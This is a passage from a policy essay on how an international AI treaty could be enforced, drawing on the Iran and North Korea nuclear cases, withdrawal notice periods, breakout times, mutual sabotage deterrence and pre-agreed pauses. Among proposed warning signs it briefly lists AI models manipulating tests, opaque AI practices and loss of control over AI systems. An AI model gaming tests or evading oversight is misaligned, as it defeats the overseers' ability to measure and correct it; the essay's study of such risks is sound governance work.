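The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3. The trigger was much the same as in 2006, but this time Russia and China voted against, and their vetoes made new sanctions unlikely. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) called them Iran's allies. The response differed because relations among the great powers had changed.

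Iran also disputes the finding. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's spokesman blamed any non-compliance on the attacks. The attacks can't explain the June 2025 finding, which came before them and concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. They are a better excuse for the later loss of access, since inspectors could reveal what the bombs missed. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

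Iran has no known nuclear weapon 24 years after the exposure of Natanz, so enforcement as a whole may have worked. The treaty provided detailed measurements and a legal basis for sanctions, but powerful states imposed the sanctions, negotiated the deal and carried out the bombing. It is too early to tell whether the bombing helped. Ray Takeyh argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* that repeated strikes may delay the programme without ending it, and could make Iran's leaders more determined to hide their work. Iran remains in the NPT for now, but the rest of the world knows much less about its uranium because of the strikes.

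### What a usable trigger needs

Each case points to a different requirement for enforcement. Outsiders have to be able to observe the trigger, and in Iraq before 1991 they could not. The trigger should also be hard for the accused state to dispute, whereas Iran has disputed that it fell out of compliance. Finally, other states must be willing to carry out the response, which they were unwilling to do in the case of North Korea.

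The trigger also has to come early enough. Let *v* be the time governments need to decide on a response, *a* the time the response needs to take effect, and *b* the breakout time, which is how long the violator needs to go from a visible violation, or from leaving the treaty, to the prohibited capability. Enforcement works in time only if

*v* + *a* < *b*.

Better inspections lengthen *b* by revealing the violation sooner. Agreeing on the response in advance shortens *v*, which took up most of the time in the nuclear cases.

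### Five possible triggers for AI

An AI treaty could use any of these events:

| Trigger | Who could observe it? | How might the state dispute it? | How early would it come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared data centre | Other governments, if it is large | It serves ordinary customers, or is too small to register | Months before training, if they spot the construction |
| Refused inspection | Everyone | The inspectors are spies, or the site is unsafe | It depends what the state is hiding |
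| Training run over the threshold | Auditors with access to records | The auditors counted separate runs as one | During training at best |
| Dangerous capability found in testing | The testers | The test is unrealistic, or safeguards block the capability | After training, but perhaps before release |
| Serious incident | Often the public | A user or hacker caused it | After some harm |

As a trigger, an undeclared data centre comes closest to meeting all the requirements. Every member would have promised to register its large sites, so a large site missing from the register would be a violation whatever its owner used it for. Inspectors would not have to understand any AI research. But this trigger would miss training in small scattered clusters or at a registered site.

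A refused inspection is also easy to establish, provided that the treaty sets a deadline. A state that has not let inspectors in within 24 hours is in violation, whatever its reasons. But a refusal is poor evidence that the state is hiding weapons. American officials made that mistake when they took Iraq's obstruction as proof. The first response should therefore be proportionate, such as cutting off chip deliveries until the inspectors get in, rather than bombing.

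Only people with access to a developer's records could tell whether the developer had crossed a training threshold, however precise the threshold looked. It would also have to fall as methods improved, or it would no longer reflect how dangerous a system was.

Tests for dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what people fear, but their results are the hardest to prove to a rival. METR had far more access than outsiders usually get when it examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

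Suppose a treaty between two governments required a pause once AI doubled the pace of progress at any company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's central estimate for the overall speed-up as about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3. One government could cite the central estimate and demand a pause, while the other could cite the bottom of the range or say that something besides AI had caused the speed-up, and neither could see most of the evidence.

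Enforcement triggered by a serious incident would come too late to prevent the harm from that incident, but reluctant governments may not act without one. Governments agreed to the Additional Protocol only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

How members could respond depends on who broke the rules. They could withhold chips or trade from a smaller state, and Miller's work on sanctions suggests that this threat would work best on states that depended on those members. If the United States or China broke the rules, the most believable threat would be that the other would resume its own development. That threat deters only a country that prefers mutual restraint to an open race.

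### Finke's four months

States can also leave a treaty lawfully. Most withdrawal clauses require some notice, to give the other members time to react:

| Agreement | Notice | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | North Korea, in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States, which left in 2002 |
| Nuclear weapons ban treaty | 12 months, longer if the state is at war | Nobody |
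| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan, in the 1930s |

Finke bases the notice period for an AI agreement on how quickly someone could build a data centre. Suppose the United States, its allies and China agree to cap training runs. A country outside the agreement, well behind in AI, then obtains enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a site for them. Members would want to be free of the limits before it could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. That is short for an international agreement. Of 86 agreements in an earlier study, only 28 percent had notice periods of about that length or shorter.

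Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country with a realistic chance of building frontier AI had joined. This makes sense, because the clause exists to protect members against outsiders. But it would also let a member leave and race to build frontier AI, and Finke's example does not cover that case.

A member that already had data centres could break out much faster. With 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of full speed, it could train a model using 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The table shows when the model would be ready if a member gave notice today and any construction took four months and could begin only after the notice expired.

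| The state that leaves | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| Has to build a data centre and respects the notice period | About 9 months |
| Has a data centre and respects the notice period | About 5 months |
| Has a data centre and starts training at once | About 1 month |

The notice period therefore helps least against the most dangerous member. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a withdrawing state to give up its large clusters first, but a state willing to train during its notice period might ignore that rule too. Other members would need to detect within days that it had started training.

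### How far AI could move while governments decide

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the time horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached about 27 hours by November 2026.

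At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months. Here is how much it would grow during some of the delays in the nuclear cases:

| Interval | Months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From Iran's 2026 referral to the Security Council's meeting on it | 1.6 | 1.4 times |
| Finke's notice period | 4 | 2.2 times |
| From the June 2025 finding against Iran to its referral | 15 | 18 times |
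| From North Korea's 2003 withdrawal to its first test | 45 | 5,800 times |

If task length grew 18 times, models would go from 27-hour tasks to tasks of about twelve working weeks. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue for four years, so the last row is not a forecast. Task length is also only a rough guide to danger, and progress might slow in a country that had just lost access to foreign chips. Even so, the Security Council's fastest step in the table took 48 days and produced no penalty. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council* (2026) reports that this step was a meeting at which the Council heard the director general. A country with its own data centres could have finished the 29-day training run within those 48 days.

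### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Countries could avoid waiting for a vote by enforcing the limits themselves, each threatening to sabotage its rival's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and expect it to arise with or without a treaty.

The threatened measures would escalate from covert interference to open attacks on data centres. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Governments would discuss these limits and add inspections over time, in the hope of making a dangerous standoff more stable.

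In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China could not watch each other well enough. Chips and data centres are visible, but better methods are not, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025. A country might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake a harmless cloud service for a threat and attack it. Spying on a rival's laboratories could also raise tensions, because the rival could not tell whether the spies wanted to monitor its work or steal it.

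False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is running a forbidden project. Spies detect such a project 90 percent of the time, but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. When they raise the alarm, there is only a 32 percent chance that the project exists (0.045 / 0.14).

Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a country which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. We can put this in numbers. If success is worth *G*, a failed attempt costs *k*, and sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, a country will still race when

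(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *k*.

If *G* is 100 and *k* is 10, the threat deters racing only when sabotage is at least 91 percent likely to succeed. If the country would also face a larger punishment that raises *k* to 100, a 50 percent chance is enough.

Enforcement might also come too late. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and related work with Oscar Delaney, Wildeford questions whether governments would see the danger in time and whether either country could gain a decisive lead when they are only months apart.

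Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that triggers need not be precise, since the United States has deterred devastating cyberattacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would provoke retaliation. Even a country that kept racing would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down.

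A race could indeed tempt countries to attack each other under any policy, but the reply about vague triggers is less convincing. A country knows when it is attacking a power grid, but a company could drift into fully automated research by letting its AI systems take over one task after another. Its government might not notice that the company had crossed a line until the sabotage began.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared their proposal to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Events since then make the comparison less encouraging. The attackers struck Iran twice in under nine months, and inspectors then lost track of the material that mattered most. Copies of model weights would be much easier to hide than uranium. China, unlike Iran, also has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate.

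### Agreeing on the brakes in advance

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a gentler response to earlier signs. The U.S. and Chinese governments would agree on warning signs and on which development steps to slow or stop when these appeared. They would only need to share a wish to avoid catastrophes such as losing control of an AI system, and could still disagree about how fast AI should advance and about privacy, censorship or military use.

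The warning signs could include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual increases in computing. Wagman would also count practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing. Verification would not have to be perfect, as long as the chance of being caught and the consequences were great enough to deter cheating.

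These signs would come earlier than most of the triggers in the table above, but they would be easier to dispute, because nobody can say exactly what rate of growth in automated research is too fast. This matters less if the response is mild, since a mistaken pause of a few weeks does far less harm than a mistaken attack. Companies also have some experience with short pauses, such as Anthropic's six-week delay.

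Governments would still have to prevent each other from blocking enforcement once a warning sign appeared. The 2015 Iran deal is a useful precedent. If one of its participants complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on schedule in September. But Russia and China rejected the move, and the sanctions did not get inspectors back into Iran's bombed nuclear sites.

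An AI agreement could work the same way. A warning sign in either country would start a 30-day pause in both, which would end early only if both governments agreed. Inspectors could use the time to find out what had happened. Pausing both countries would make the rule easier to accept, because neither would lose ground to the other while the facts were in doubt. But it would also tempt the country that was behind to raise alarms whenever its rival neared a breakthrough. Limiting each government to a few alarms a year would discourage this, but a government that had used up its alarms would have no quick way to respond to a real danger.
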